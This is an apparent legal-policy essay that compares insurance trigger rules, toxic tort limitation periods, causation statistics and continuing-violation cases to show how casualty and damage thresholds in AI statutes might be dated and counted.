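American Home Products faced 54 lawsuits over six medicines, among them oral contraceptives and DES, a synthetic hormone. Its policies with Liberty Mutual ended on November 1, 1976, and in every suit the injury became apparent after that date. The company wanted an exposure or continuous trigger, and the insurer wanted a manifestation trigger.

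In *American Home Products Corporation v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1984), the Second Circuit said that the injury itself had to happen during the policy period, even if nobody could prove it until years afterward. The judges found that both sides were departing from the policy's text. Exposure causes an injury and normally comes before it, and symptoms reveal an injury that may have existed for some time.

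The trial judge had required the injury to be "diagnosable and compensable" during the policy period, but the Second Circuit removed both requirements. A doctor who finds an illness at an advanced stage can sometimes infer that it began well before any test could have detected it. In the worker's case, a pathologist might conclude in 1996 that the scarring was already a real injury in 1983. The 1983 policy would then cover it, as would the later policies if the injury kept progressing.

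This is probably the most faithful reading of the standard wording, but it takes a lot of work to apply. The court refused to issue one ruling for all 54 suits, because the date depended on the drug and the injury in each. Deciding each suit separately is close to the case-by-case inquiry that everyone in *Forty-Eight Insulations* had wanted to avoid.

The same trigger can give a much simpler answer for buildings. In *Maryland Casualty Co. v. W.R. Grace Co.*, as summarized by ELR, the court applied New York law and held that asbestos damaged buildings when builders installed it, regardless of when the damage was discovered. It also held that the damage did not continue after installation.

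### Dividing the bill

When several policies cover the same injury, someone has to divide the payment among them. Suppose the worker's family wins $1.56 million. The manufacturer had a policy every year from 1970 to 1985, each paying at most $500,000 per injured person, and then chose to go without insurance.

| Trigger and rule for dividing the payment | Insurers pay | Manufacturer pays |
|---|---|---|
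| Exposure, pro rata | $1,560,000 ($260,000 for each of 6 years) | $0 |
| Manifestation | $0 | $1,560,000 |
| Continuous, pro rata | $960,000 ($60,000 for each of 16 insured years) | $600,000 |
| Continuous, all sums without stacking | $500,000 | $1,060,000 |
| Continuous, all sums with stacking | $1,560,000 | $0 |

Pro rata allocation divides the damages over the relevant years, and the manufacturer pays for any year in which it had no insurance. The district court in *Forty-Eight Insulations* used this method, and the Sixth Circuit approved it. The company had proposed giving earlier policies a larger share, because fibers inhaled early have longer to do damage. Under that proposal, three insurers that each covered three of nine years of exposure would have paid 9/18, 6/18 and 3/18 of the damages. The judges preferred equal thirds, because under the company's proposal an insurer's share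 would depend on when it happened to sell its policy.

The "all sums" rule takes its name from the insurer's promise to pay "all sums" that the policyholder owes for an injury. The manufacturer can pick any policy that applies and have that insurer pay the full damages, up to the policy's limit. That insurer may then recover shares from the others. The D.C. Circuit adopted all sums for Keene but did not let the company add together, or "stack", the limits of successive policies. Without stacking, the manufacturer in the example recovers less under all sums than under pro rata, because it can collect only one policy's $500,000 limit. A single policy with a $2 million limit would have paid everything.

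Judge Wald disagreed with the all-sums ruling. She did not see why a company that had chosen to go uninsured for some years should be as secure as one that had bought insurance every year. She would have made Keene pay a share for the years it chose to go uninsured, though apparently not for years when it could no longer buy insurance.

California went further than *Keene*. In *State of California v. Continental Insurance Company* (2012), a case about the cost of cleaning up the Stringfellow site, the California Supreme Court approved all sums with stacking, according to Justia's summary (*State v. Cont'l Ins. Co.*). *Calif. Longtail Ruling Continues Policyholder-Friendly Trend* (2024), by the law firm Covington, describes this line of decisions as protecting policyholders from receiving less cover than they bought.

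### Policies that date the claim

An insurer can avoid most of this by selling a "claims-made" policy, which covers claims made against the policyholder during the policy period. If the example worker sues in 1996, the 1996 policy applies, and nobody has to decide when the scarring became an injury.

Claims-made policies still depend on some dates earlier than the claim. Many have a retroactive date and don't cover claims about conduct before it. A manufacturer whose 1996 policy had a retroactive date of 1980 would have no cover for asbestos it sold in 1972. A company can also buy "tail" cover, which gives it extra time to report claims after a policy ends. These terms cause less trouble than a trigger does, because a sale or a merger is usually much easier to date than the start of a disease, but they can leave gaps. David Halbreich, an insurance lawyer at Reed Smith, says in Help Net Security's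 *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* that after a merger, a claim about conduct both before and after the closing date may fall outside both the old policy's tail cover and the new policy.

Claims-made policies may also treat related claims as one claim made on the date of the first. If a second worker sues in 1999 over the same failure to warn, the insurer may assign that lawsuit to the 1996 policy. This can hurt the policyholder if earlier claims have used up the 1996 limit, or help the policyholder if the older policy had better terms.

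### How AI insurance handles timing

Two important kinds of policy for AI companies are typically claims-made: directors and officers insurance, which covers wrongful acts by a company's leaders, and errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in its professional services. The interviewer asked Halbreich about a customer who discovers that a model's outputs have been getting worse for eighteen months. He answered that the policy in force when the customer makes the claim applies, unless its retroactive date excludes the original error. He suggests that AI companies get the earliest retroactive date they can, because their errors may take a long time to produce claims.

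Physical injury is different, because insurers still often write general liability policies on an occurrence basis. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One of them, the one-page *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a trained machine-learning system that can create content such as text or code. It contains no dates and no rule for an injury that begins before the exclusion applies and appears afterward.

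The trigger therefore matters again as insurers add AI exclusions. Suppose a company's policies exclude AI from 2026 onward, but its 2025 policy does not. A model helps design a product that starts harming people's lungs in 2025, and doctors detect the first disease in 2035. Under a manifestation trigger, the company has no cover. Under an exposure or continuous trigger, the 2025 policy would probably cover the claims, as old policies did for asbestos after insurers had stopped covering it in new ones.

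In July 2026 it was still unclear how many insurers would use the exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption in most lines of insurance but thought some insurers would charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them. No leading court decision had interpreted the exclusions. The insurer Berkley has a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies.

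Thomas Bentz, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, said in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that people were still working out whether general liability or cyber insurance should cover bodily injury caused by an AI program. Since cyber liability policies are usually claims-made, the answer could determine whether the relevant date is that of the injury or the lawsuit.

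### Using a trigger for a statutory threshold

The D.C. Circuit held that another field's definition of "injury" is helpful only if the word is used for a similar purpose there, and for this reason it considered limitation-period cases "not at all relevant" to insurance. An AI statute uses the word for yet another purpose, which is a reason for caution about having a state regulator use one of these insurance triggers to count casualties.

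The insurance decisions also depended heavily on a preference for coverage. Forty-Eight Insulations had insurance during many of the exposure years, and the court chose exposure. Eagle-Picher had insurance only later, and the court chose manifestation. Keene would have had gaps under either rule, and the court chose both. The First Circuit came close to saying this when it remarked that a court guided by maximum coverage would have had difficulty rejecting its result. This preference has no obvious equivalent under SB 53, because a developer hasn't bought anything from California. A judge might read a safety law broadly to protect the public, or a penalty narrowly to protect the developer.

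Insurance courts were also dating injuries that people already knew about, with a cause that was established or at least alleged, and the date decided which company would pay. For a threshold, the date can decide whether a duty exists at all. Suppose 50 other people were seriously hurt before 1970, and the example worker is the fifty-first. The threshold is then crossed in 1970 under the exposure trigger, 1983 under injury-in-fact and 1995 under manifestation. An insurer can pay in 1998 for an injury dated to 1970, but a developer could not have reported that injury in 1970, because no doctor could detect it until 1995.

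The continuous trigger dates the injury to the whole span from 1970 to 1995. This works for insurance because several policies can cover one injury, but a regulator needs the single day on which a count first exceeds 50. A regulator who picked the first day of the span would be using the exposure trigger, and one who picked the last would be using the manifestation trigger. So the continuous trigger doesn't really give a regulator a separate option.

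The statutes count *serious* injuries, while the insurance policies covered any bodily injury. A microscopic scar that most city residents also have is hard to call serious, which leaves manifestation and injury-in-fact as the more plausible models. They give different dates for an undetected tumor, which may already be serious although nobody knows about it. Manifestation seems better for a duty to act, because someone could at least discover the injury on the date it is counted. Injury-in-fact would work better with a closed counting window. If the window ended ten years after a release, a tumor that had existed in the ninth year could still count when doctors found it in the twelfth. Neither trigger determines when a detectable disease becomes serious, which may take years with asbestosis.

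Insurance triggers also date each victim's injury separately. Eagle-Picher proposed that once one person's disease appeared during a policy period, that policy should cover everyone harmed by the same exposure. The First Circuit rejected this because the policies tied coverage to each claimant's own injury. A regulator could use an insurance trigger to date each of the 51 casualties, but would need another rule to decide which belong to the same incident.

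Related-claims clauses group people, but they would work badly here. If every later casualty were given the date of the first, 51 casualties would be counted on a day when only one person was known to be ill.

Property damage presents a similar choice. In a California case that the state's Supreme Court discussed in *Montrose*, a cracked swimming pool leaked onto neighboring land from July 1979 to November 1980. One insurer's liability cover ended in July 1980 and another's began, and the appeals court held both responsible for the continuing damage. For an owner's own property insurance, however, California uses manifestation, so the loss falls on whichever insurer covered the property when the owner knew or should have known of appreciable damage. Applied to the $1 billion threshold, the liability approach would count damage from a slow infrastructure failure as it happened, while the property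 approach would start counting only when the owners could have noticed it.

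## How toxic tort law treats disease that appears long after exposure

Workers exposed to asbestos could run out of time to sue before they knew they were ill. Toxic tort law, the rules for lawsuits over harm from dangerous substances, has been adapting to diseases that develop slowly since the 1940s, so it has answers to several questions that the AI statutes leave open.

### How long cancers take to appear

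The World Trade Center Health Program treats people who breathed the dust and smoke of the September 11 attacks. It covers a cancer only if enough time passed between exposure and diagnosis for the exposure to have caused it. The program's administrator set these minimum latency periods in *Minimum Latency & Types or Categories of Cancer* (Howard, 2012).

| Cancer | Shortest latency the program accepts | Latencies in the research Howard reviewed |
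|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs | 11 years | Median of 32 years in 1,105 asbestos cases; 96% took at least 20 years and 33% at least 40 |
| Leukemia and lymphoma | 146 days | Roughly 1.5 to 35 years for leukemia, 2 to 10 years for lymphoma |
| Most solid cancers | 4 years | 6.6 to 57 years in one model; for lung cancer, at least 5 years after chromium, 9 after soot and 19 after asbestos |

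The minimums for leukemia and solid cancers are deliberately generous. They come from low estimates in models of radiation risk, and the program's policy is to resolve uncertainty in such models in the patient's favor. They can be used to rule out an exposure as the cause of a cancer that appeared too soon afterward, but not to predict when most of the cancers will appear.

A counting window that closed ten years after exposure would miss every mesothelioma in that review and probably most solid cancers, but it would include a fair number of leukemias. A heavier dose would do little to move the missed cancers inside the window. Howard found evidence that heavier exposure gives more people cancer, but not that it makes each cancer appear sooner. The fifty-first case would still come earlier, because there would be more cases each year.

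### The discovery rule

A two- or three-year limitation period that started at exposure would end before nearly all of these diseases appeared. New York had a rule like this for half a century. Its courts held in 1936 that the limitation period for a claim over harmful dust started when the worker inhaled it.

The U.S. Supreme Court took a different view in the case of Tom Urie, who spent about thirty years as a fireman on steam locomotives, breathing silica dust from the sand that trains drop on the rails for grip. He became too ill to work in May 1940, and within weeks doctors diagnosed silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. He sued in November 1941 under a federal law with a three-year filing limit.

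In *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), the railroad argued that Urie's time to sue had run out because he must have had silicosis before November 1938 without knowing it, or alternatively that every breath of dust was a separate wrong and he could recover only for his last eighteen months at work. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. It did not believe Congress had meant to take away a worker's claim because of "blameless ignorance". It also held that no single date of contact with the dust could be the date of injury, because the harm came from the accumulation, and that Urie was injured when the accumulated effects showed themselves. This rule is close to the manifestation trigger in insurance law.

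Urie learned that he was ill and what had made him ill at about the same time. When those discoveries come years apart, courts have to choose which one starts the time limit for suing. William Kubrick lost some of his hearing after a veterans' hospital treated his infected leg with the antibiotic neomycin. He learned of the likely cause in January 1969 but did not sue until 1972, after another doctor told him the treatment had been improper. In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), reproduced by LSU Law, the Supreme Court held that the two-year limit began once he knew of the injury and its cause, even if he did not know that anyone had been negligent. His suit was therefore too late.

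In California, the time limit for suing starts to run when the plaintiff suspects wrongdoing. Christine Jolly's mother took DES, the synthetic hormone in the *American Home Products* insurance case, while pregnant with her. In 1972 Jolly learned of this and of a precancerous condition that she suspected DES had caused. She couldn't find out which company had made the pills, which made a lawsuit close to hopeless. In March 1980 the state's highest court relaxed the rule on identifying the manufacturer, and Jolly sued within a year. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1988), the same court ruled unanimously that she had waited too long. The one-year period began when a plaintiff "suspects, or should suspect, that she has been wronged" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Justices Again Broaden Legal Protections for Drug Makers*), even if she could not name the wrongdoer.

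California has since become more lenient. For most toxic exposures, people now have two years from when they knew or should have known of the injury, its physical cause and enough facts to suspect wrongdoing. In *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), the court let a surgical patient add a claim against a stapler's maker if a reasonable investigation would not have revealed the possible defect earlier. If courts applied this reasoning to AI, the victims of the poisoned reservoir might have longer to sue the developer than the poisoner, because people could suspect a poisoning years before anyone learned that a model had helped.

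New York abandoned its exposure rule in 1986 with section 214-c of its civil practice code. The state Assembly had repeatedly passed bills that would have started the time limit for suing only when the victim discovered both the injury and its cause, according to *Giordano v. Market America Inc.*, a 2010 decision of the state's highest court. The compromise that became law gives victims three years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury alone. "Injury" here means the physical condition, so the three years run even for someone who knows they have a tumor but not what caused it. Victims who discover the cause less than five years after the injury get one more year, but if the ordinary three years have passed, they must prove that science could not have identified the cause before then.

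Suppose investigators link the reservoir disease to the compound in June 2036. A surviving victim who fell ill in 2032 could sue in New York until June 2037, but one who fell ill in January 2031 could not, because more than five years passed between the illness and the discovery of its cause. The exception is therefore least likely to help the earliest victims, whose illnesses usually lead investigators to the cause.

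If a regulator counted casualties the way New York dates injuries, each person would enter the count when their illness became apparent. If the count also required a known cause, it would stay at zero until someone found the cause and then jump, perhaps to well past 50 in one day. The Supreme Court has refused to apply the discovery rule when the government seeks a civil penalty, so a regulator can't assume that the limitations period for penalties will start only on discovery.

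### Statutes of repose

A discovery rule can leave a company open to lawsuits indefinitely. Legislatures can set a final cutoff with a statute of repose, because witnesses die, records disappear, and companies want to know when their liability ends. The period runs from the defendant's act, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

CTS Corporation made electronics at a site in North Carolina from 1959 to 1985 and sold the land in 1987. The later owners and their neighbors sued in 2011. They said they had learned from the Environmental Protection Agency in 2009 that their groundwater was contaminated, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Decides CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*. North Carolina barred claims brought more than ten years after the defendant's last act, so the deadline to sue had passed in 1997, twelve years before they learned of the contamination.

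The owners relied on 42 U.S.C. 9658, which Congress added to the law on hazardous waste sites in 1986. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds that CERCLA Does Not Preempt State Statutes* (2014) explains that the provision imposes a discovery rule on state lawsuits over releases of hazardous substances. Under this rule, a state's limitation period starts no earlier than the date the plaintiff knew or should have known that the substance caused the harm.

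In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that this provision changes statutes of limitations but not statutes of repose. A limitation period encourages people to pursue their claims promptly, so it makes sense to start it when they learn of the harm. A repose period reflects a legislature's decision that a defendant should eventually be free of liability, regardless of what the victim knew. The provision's text referred only to statutes of limitations. An expert group had advised Congress in 1982 that states should adopt discovery rules and also repeal their statutes of repose, so the majority thought Congress had known the difference. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the ruling would encourage polluters to hide contamination until the repose period ended.

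North Carolina then exempted groundwater contamination from its statute of repose (Barclay, 2015). Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the old ten-year limit had ever applied to disease. The Eleventh Circuit held in 2014 that it had, but the Fourth Circuit rejected that reading in 2016 in a leukemia case against CTS.

A repose period works like a closed counting window that starts at the defendant's conduct. This is the harshest starting point for victims because the time between the conduct and their exposure also uses up part of the period.

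### How Congress reopened the Camp Lejeune claims

The Eleventh Circuit's ruling concerned Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina where solvents and benzene contaminated the drinking water between 1953 and 1987. Mary Freshwater lived there in the late 1970s and early 1980s and died in 2013 of two types of acute leukemia. Under the court's reading, the deadline for suing over the water passed no later than 1997. The ruling led to the dismissal of the lawsuits that families had already filed.

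Congress reversed this result in August 2022 with the Camp Lejeune Justice Act, part of the *Honoring our PACT Act of 2022* (2022). People who had spent at least 30 days at the base during those years could file claims even if a statute of limitations or repose would otherwise have barred them. They had two years to file, and the Navy stopped taking new claims after August 10, 2024.

Congress removed one cutoff but, in the same section, created another by limiting the Act to claims that had accrued before it became law. Someone exposed in 1985 who first fell ill in 2023 therefore probably can't use the Act. If the longest latencies in Howard's review are right, some solid cancers from the water could still appear in the 2040s.

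By mid-September 2026, people had filed 408,500 claims with the Navy and 3,784 lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Settlement of Camp Lejeune case shows dilemma facing many victims* (2026). The government had offered settlements to 3,637 of the Navy claimants and paid $872 million to 2,822 people. Most of these settlements come from a voluntary scheme that pays $100,000 to $450,000 depending on the disease and the time spent at the base, plus $100,000 for a death. Freshwater's daughter received $400,000. The scheme covers only disease that was diagnosed or treated between two years after the first exposure and 35 years after the last.

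Problems with records account for much of the gap between claims and payments. In the United States' *Notice of CLJA Settlement Status Pursuant to Court Order* (2026), filed in June, government lawyers said that only about 13,000 claims alleged a disease on the scheme's list and had at least three supporting documents. Of those, fewer than 2% had enough evidence to send on for settlement approval. Claimants and the government were still arguing over military records in November. *First Camp Lejeune Justice Act trial ends* (Weston, 2026) reports that the first trial under the Camp Lejeune Justice Act ended in late October with no timeline for a ruling. An October 30 deadline for a general settlement framework passed with no public announcement.

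These totals are hard to use as a count of victims. Many of the 408,500 claimants may have diseases that the water didn't cause, while some people it killed left nobody to file a claim. The number of paid claims depends mostly on who still has paperwork from forty years ago. A count that starts decades after exposure will probably miss many casualties for the same reason.

### People who are exposed but not ill

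All of these rules assume that the victim eventually gets sick. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for the Metro-North railroad, was not sick when he sued for his distress and the cost of future medical checkups. For about an hour each working day over three years, he had removed insulation that covered him in asbestos dust. His experts put his added risk of dying of an asbestos-related disease at between 1% and 5%.

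In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled against a railroad worker who had been exposed to asbestos but was not ill, and who sought damages for emotional distress and a lump sum for future medical checkups. Federal law let railroad workers recover for distress if they had suffered a "physical impact", but the Court held that contact with a substance that might cause disease much later was not enough. On the checkups, the justices noted that tens of millions of Americans might have had exposure that justified medical testing. They worried about unlimited liability and about claims from healthy people using up money that the sick would need.

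Six years later, in *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers*, the Court ruled five to four for six retired railroad workers who had asbestosis and feared cancer. Because they were already ill, they could recover damages for that fear as part of the suffering their disease caused, if they proved that the fear was genuine and serious. The workers in both cases had breathed asbestos and faced a higher risk of cancer, but the outcomes differed because only the *Ayers* workers had a diagnosable disease.

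State courts disagree about whether people with no present injury can make a defendant pay for medical monitoring, meaning tests that could catch a disease early. Among the three states with AI statutes, only California clearly allows it. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a case about toxic waste in well water, the California Supreme Court let exposed people recover the cost of tests that a reasonable doctor would recommend. In 2013, New York's highest court declined to create such a claim for healthy smokers. In 2020, the Illinois Supreme Court held that Chicago residents who had drunk lead-contaminated water could not sue over an increased risk alone.

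Even *Potter* gives little support for counting exposed people as casualties. The California court treated testing as a cost that the polluter should bear, and didn't hold that exposure was itself an injury, let alone a serious one. The cost of testing also wouldn't count toward the AI statutes' $1 billion threshold, which covers only property.

### Two diseases from one exposure

Henry Wilson, an insulation worker, learned in 1973 that he had mild asbestosis. In 1978 doctors found mesothelioma, and he died within months. His widow sued asbestos manufacturers in 1979, and they argued that the three-year period for filing suit had started with the first diagnosis.

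In *Wilson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp.* (1982), the D.C. Circuit held, in an opinion by then-Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, that Wilson's asbestosis diagnosis did not start the time limit for suing over a separate and distinct disease. Otherwise, Wilson would have had to sue over his cancer in 1973, when he didn't have it and would probably never get it. A court would have rejected that claim as speculative, and would have rejected a claim filed after the cancer appeared as too late. The California Supreme Court took the same approach in 2011 for a former smoker who developed lung cancer more than a decade after a different lung disease.

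This two-disease rule also makes it easier to refuse damages to people like Buckley, since they can still sue if cancer comes.

Under the AI statutes, someone with two diseases would still count once, but the rule could change when that person is counted. A mild first disease may not be a "serious" injury, in which case a regulator who followed *Wilson* would count the person when the cancer appeared. If the first disease were serious, the person would already have been counted by then.

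### Proving what caused a common disease

Asbestos causes most mesotheliomas, so doctors who find one usually suspect asbestos exposure. But most cancers have many possible causes and look the same whatever the cause, so courts often rely on statistics from groups of people to decide what caused a person's cancer.

The relative risk, RR, is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. If the unexposed rate is 1, the exposed rate is RR, and RR − 1 of that is extra. The share of the exposed group's cases that the exposure accounts for, called the attributable fraction, is therefore

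(RR − 1) / RR.

The attributable fraction is 20% at a relative risk (RR) of 1.25, 50% at an RR of 2, and 90% at an RR of 10. A plaintiff in a civil case has to show that the exposure "more likely than not" caused the disease, which means a probability above 50%. If nothing else distinguishes one patient from another, the attributable fraction is the best estimate of that probability for each patient, so an RR above 2 is enough.

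Suppose 200 people in an exposed town develop the same cancer, when 140 cases would have been expected without the exposure. The relative risk is 200/140, or about 1.43, and the attributable fraction is 60/200, or 30%. The exposure probably caused about 60 of the cancers, but each patient can show only a 30% chance of being one of the 60, so all 200 lose and the polluter pays nothing. If 80 cases had been expected instead, the relative risk would be 2.5 and each patient's probability would be 60%. All 200 could then win, and the polluter would pay for 80 cancers it probably didn't cause.

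Courts differ on how strictly to require proof that an exposure more than doubled the risk of disease. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit required this proof from parents who blamed the morning sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. New Jersey's Supreme Court was more flexible in *Landrigan v. Celotex Corp.* (1992), where the relative risk of colon cancer from asbestos was 1.55. It let an expert argue that the patient's own history, such as heavy exposure and no family history of the disease, raised the probability that asbestos was the cause above the group average. Considering individual history seems right in principle, although it can also weaken a plaintiff's case, for example if they smoked.

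The formula can also understate causation. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988 that an exposure may bring forward a cancer the person would have had later anyway. Someone who gets cancer at 55 instead of 75 has been harmed, but may add nothing to the excess in a study that follows everyone to 80. The 60 in the example could therefore be too low, and it's impossible to tell by how much from group statistics alone.

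The Camp Lejeune Justice Act requires only that a causal link be "at least as likely as not", according to a guide from the Antonin Scalia Law School. That helps a claimant whose probability of causation is exactly 50%, but not one at 30%. Some compensation statutes avoid the problem by presuming the cause. The law professor David Rosenberg went further in 1984, proposing that each of the 200 patients receive 30% of their damages, so that the polluter would pay for 60 cancers in total. Courts have mostly not adopted his proposal for cases like this.

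### Counting at exposure, at diagnosis or by expected number

The choice of rule could decide whether the town's 200 cancers cross a threshold of 50. Suppose 10,000 people drank the contaminated water in 2030. The 140 cancers expected without the contamination appear evenly from 2030 through 2054, and the 60 extra ones appear at four a year from 2040.

| Counting rule | Final count | Crossing date |
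|---|---|---|
| Everyone exposed | 10,000 | 2030 |
| Every diagnosis, with no test of cause | 200 | 2039 |
| Diagnoses with a probability of causation above 50% | 0 | Never |
| Extra cases, as they appear | 60 | 2052 |
| Extra cases, forecast from the dose | 60 | 2030 |

Counting everyone exposed would make almost any leak a catastrophe, and *Buckley* is a good reason not to call those people injured. Counting every diagnosis would include cancers the water did not cause, so the count would pass 50 one year before the water had caused any. Requiring proof for each case fits the way courts treat individuals, but the count could then stay at zero forever for an event that gave 60 people cancer.

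The expected number comes closest to the actual harm. It suits the forecasts developers make before releasing a model, since nobody has to identify the victims in advance. But the forecast in the last row, like the collective-dose test proposed for nuclear accidents, wouldn't work for a newly designed compound.

It is less clear that an expected number could prove harm that has already happened. The statutes don't say that anyone must name the people killed or hurt. But the 140 is an average, and the actual number of cancers that would have occurred without the water would vary by about 12 in either direction. In 2052 the chance that the water had caused more than 50 cancers would be only slightly better than even. By the end of 2054 it would be about 79%, if the average is right. A regulator could then show that the event had more likely than not crossed the threshold, without being able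 to show that the water had more likely than not caused the cancer of any one of the 200 patients.

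## When gradual harm is treated as one continuing wrong

The contaminated water in the last example was a single cause whose effects took decades to appear. Sometimes the cause itself unfolds over years, and no one part of it does much damage. American courts have faced this problem mostly in cases about discrimination, billing and pollution, where someone sues late and the defendant says the early acts are too old to sue over. Before a court can say when a wrong happened, it has to decide what counts as one wrong. The words "single incident" in the AI statutes raise the same question.

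Courts have developed three ideas:

- A *continuing violation* is a series of acts that the law treats as one wrong. The victim can sue within the limitation period after the last act and recover for the whole series.
- Under *continuous accrual*, each act is a separate wrong with its own limitation period. The victim can sue over the recent acts but not the old ones.
- *Continuing effects* are the later consequences of an act that is over. They don't extend the time to sue.

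Judges often use "continuing violation" for all of these. Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Midwest Generation, LLC* (2013), called the phrase ambiguous and then used it for what California courts call continuous accrual.

### Many acts, one wrong

Havens Realty ran apartment complexes near Richmond, Virginia. Sylvia Coleman, a Black "tester" who posed as a renter to collect evidence, said the company told her four times that it had no apartments, while telling white testers that it did. The Fair Housing Act gave people 180 days to sue. All four conversations were older than that when she sued, but a fifth incident, involving a Black man named Coles, was recent enough.

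In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court treated the same conversations as one continuing wrong for one claim and four separate wrongs for another, depending on the right each claim asserted. Coleman and another tester claimed that the company's practice of steering renters by race had deprived them of life in an integrated neighborhood. That claim was in time because the practice had continued through a fifth incident, a lie to a renter named Coles, which fell within the filing period. Coleman's separate claim that the company had lied to her was too late. The Court considered the four lies to her isolated, and the later lie to Coles did not deprive her of truthful information.

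The Supreme Court drew the line more sharply in *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002). Abner Morgan said that Amtrak had discriminated against him for being Black, from when it hired him in 1990 until it fired him in 1995. He had 300 days to file a charge, so only events since May 1994 fell within the deadline. All nine justices agreed that a "discrete act", such as firing someone or refusing a promotion, happens on one day, and that a worker who waits too long to file a charge over it loses the claim, even if the act is related to later ones.

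A hostile work environment consists of repeated insults and slights, and one of them alone may not break the law. Five justices held that the whole environment is one unlawful practice, so a charge is on time if any act that contributed to it falls within the filing period. If a worker is harassed on days 1 to 100 and again on day 401, a charge filed in time for the last act can also cover the earlier ones. It can't if the last act is unrelated to them, or if the employer did something in between that ended the first environment.

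The majority added that the practice has "occurred" once there is enough harassment to support a claim, even if more follows. A casualty threshold could work the same way for a gradual cause. The event would qualify on the date the number of casualties reached the threshold, and later victims would count toward the same total.

### A finished act with lasting effects

Lilly Ledbetter worked at a Goodyear tire plant in Alabama from 1979 to 1998. She said supervisors had given her poor evaluations because of her sex, which kept her raises small, and by the end she earned much less than any of the men. A jury found for her. She had 180 days to file a charge, and she argued that each recent paycheck was a new violation because it would have been larger without the old evaluations.

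Lilly Ledbetter lost her pay discrimination case, *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (2007), five to four. The majority treated each decision about her pay as a discrete act, complete when Goodyear made it and told her. Later paychecks only carried forward the effects of those decisions, and "current effects alone cannot breathe life into prior, uncharged discrimination". In an earlier case, an employer had kept paying Black workers less under a pay scale left over from segregation. The majority distinguished that case because an employer that keeps using a discriminatory scale violates the law with every paycheck, whereas Ledbetter had not shown that Goodyear's pay system was itself discriminatory.

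Congress reversed the result with the *Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009*. A violation now occurs each time an employer pays wages that result even partly from a discriminatory decision. Congress backdated the change to May 28, 2007, the day before the Court ruled, but limited back pay to the two years before the charge. This rule is close to continuous accrual but more generous, because a worker can recover for a longer period than the 180 or 300 days allowed for filing. Legislators can therefore choose to let lasting effects restart a clock, but they didn't do so in the AI statutes.

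### A new clock for each act

Jamshid Aryeh leased two copiers for his copy shop from Canon. He said Canon charged him for at least 5,028 test copies that its technicians ran during 17 service visits between February 2002 and November 2004. He sued in January 2008 under a law with a four-year limit. The lower courts dismissed the case because the first overcharge was almost six years old.

In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the Supreme Court of California unanimously revived part of Aryeh's suit. It agreed that the charges were not a continuing violation. That doctrine protects people who can't tell when a series of small harms has become serious enough to sue over. Aryeh had noticed the charges from the start and could have sued over any of them. But Canon had a duty not to put unfair charges on each monthly bill, and each breach of that duty started a new four-year period for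 suing. Aryeh could therefore sue over charges from January 2004 onward, but not over earlier ones.

The court's reason was that a company which escaped a lawsuit over its first overcharge would otherwise be free to repeat it forever.

### Nuisances that can stop

Property law has a version of this for nuisances, which are interferences with someone's use of land, such as smoke, noise or seeping chemicals. A nuisance is permanent if nobody can reasonably end it, as with a building that juts over a boundary. The neighbor must then claim all past and future loss in one suit, filed within the limitation period. A nuisance that could stop, such as airport noise, is continuing. The neighbor can sue repeatedly until it stops, but each time only for recent harm.

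In a 1996 case about land that the rocket maker Aerojet had contaminated, the California Supreme Court held that contamination is a continuing nuisance only if someone could clean it up by reasonable means and at reasonable cost. The owners had not proved this, so their claim was too late. Awkwardly, this rule can give owners the least time to sue over the worst contamination, because nobody can afford to remove it.

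Under this test, harm from a deployed model is continuing, since its developer can switch the model off. Harm from stolen weights that thousands of people have already copied is more like a permanent nuisance.

### Power plants built without a permit

The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds or substantially modifies a large source of pollution in certain areas. To get one, the company must install the best available pollution controls. Commonwealth Edison modified five coal plants in Illinois between 1994 and 1999 without permits, because it thought it didn't need them. The federal government and Illinois sued in 2009, well after the five-year limit, and argued that every day a plant ran without the permit was a new violation.

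Easterbrook's court disagreed because the section, captioned "Preconstruction requirements", governs what a company must do before it builds, so the violation was complete when construction began. He saw nothing in the text to suggest that a new violation would occur every day "until the end of the universe". Other rules covered the plants' present emissions, and he cited *Ledbetter* for the point that lasting consequences of an old act are not new wrongs.

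The Third Circuit reached the same conclusion the next month in *United States v. EME Homer City Generation, L.P.*, joining the Seventh, Eighth and Eleventh Circuits (Piatt, 2013). The owners at the time of the alleged violations had since sold the plant. Arnold & Porter explained that the buyers could be liable only if the violation had continued after the sale. The Justice Department asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider (Inside Energy & Environment, *DOJ Seeks En Banc Review of New Source Review Statute of Limitations Decision*, 2013).

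The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in 2007, when it reversed a judgment for the Tennessee Valley Authority in a similar case that ELR summarized. Easterbrook thought the disagreement was smaller than it seemed, because the Sixth Circuit had relied on Tennessee rules that required certain plants to *use* the best controls. If he was right, the courts were mostly interpreting different rules. Building without a permit is a single violation, but a plant that is required to use controls can commit a new violation each day it operates without them.

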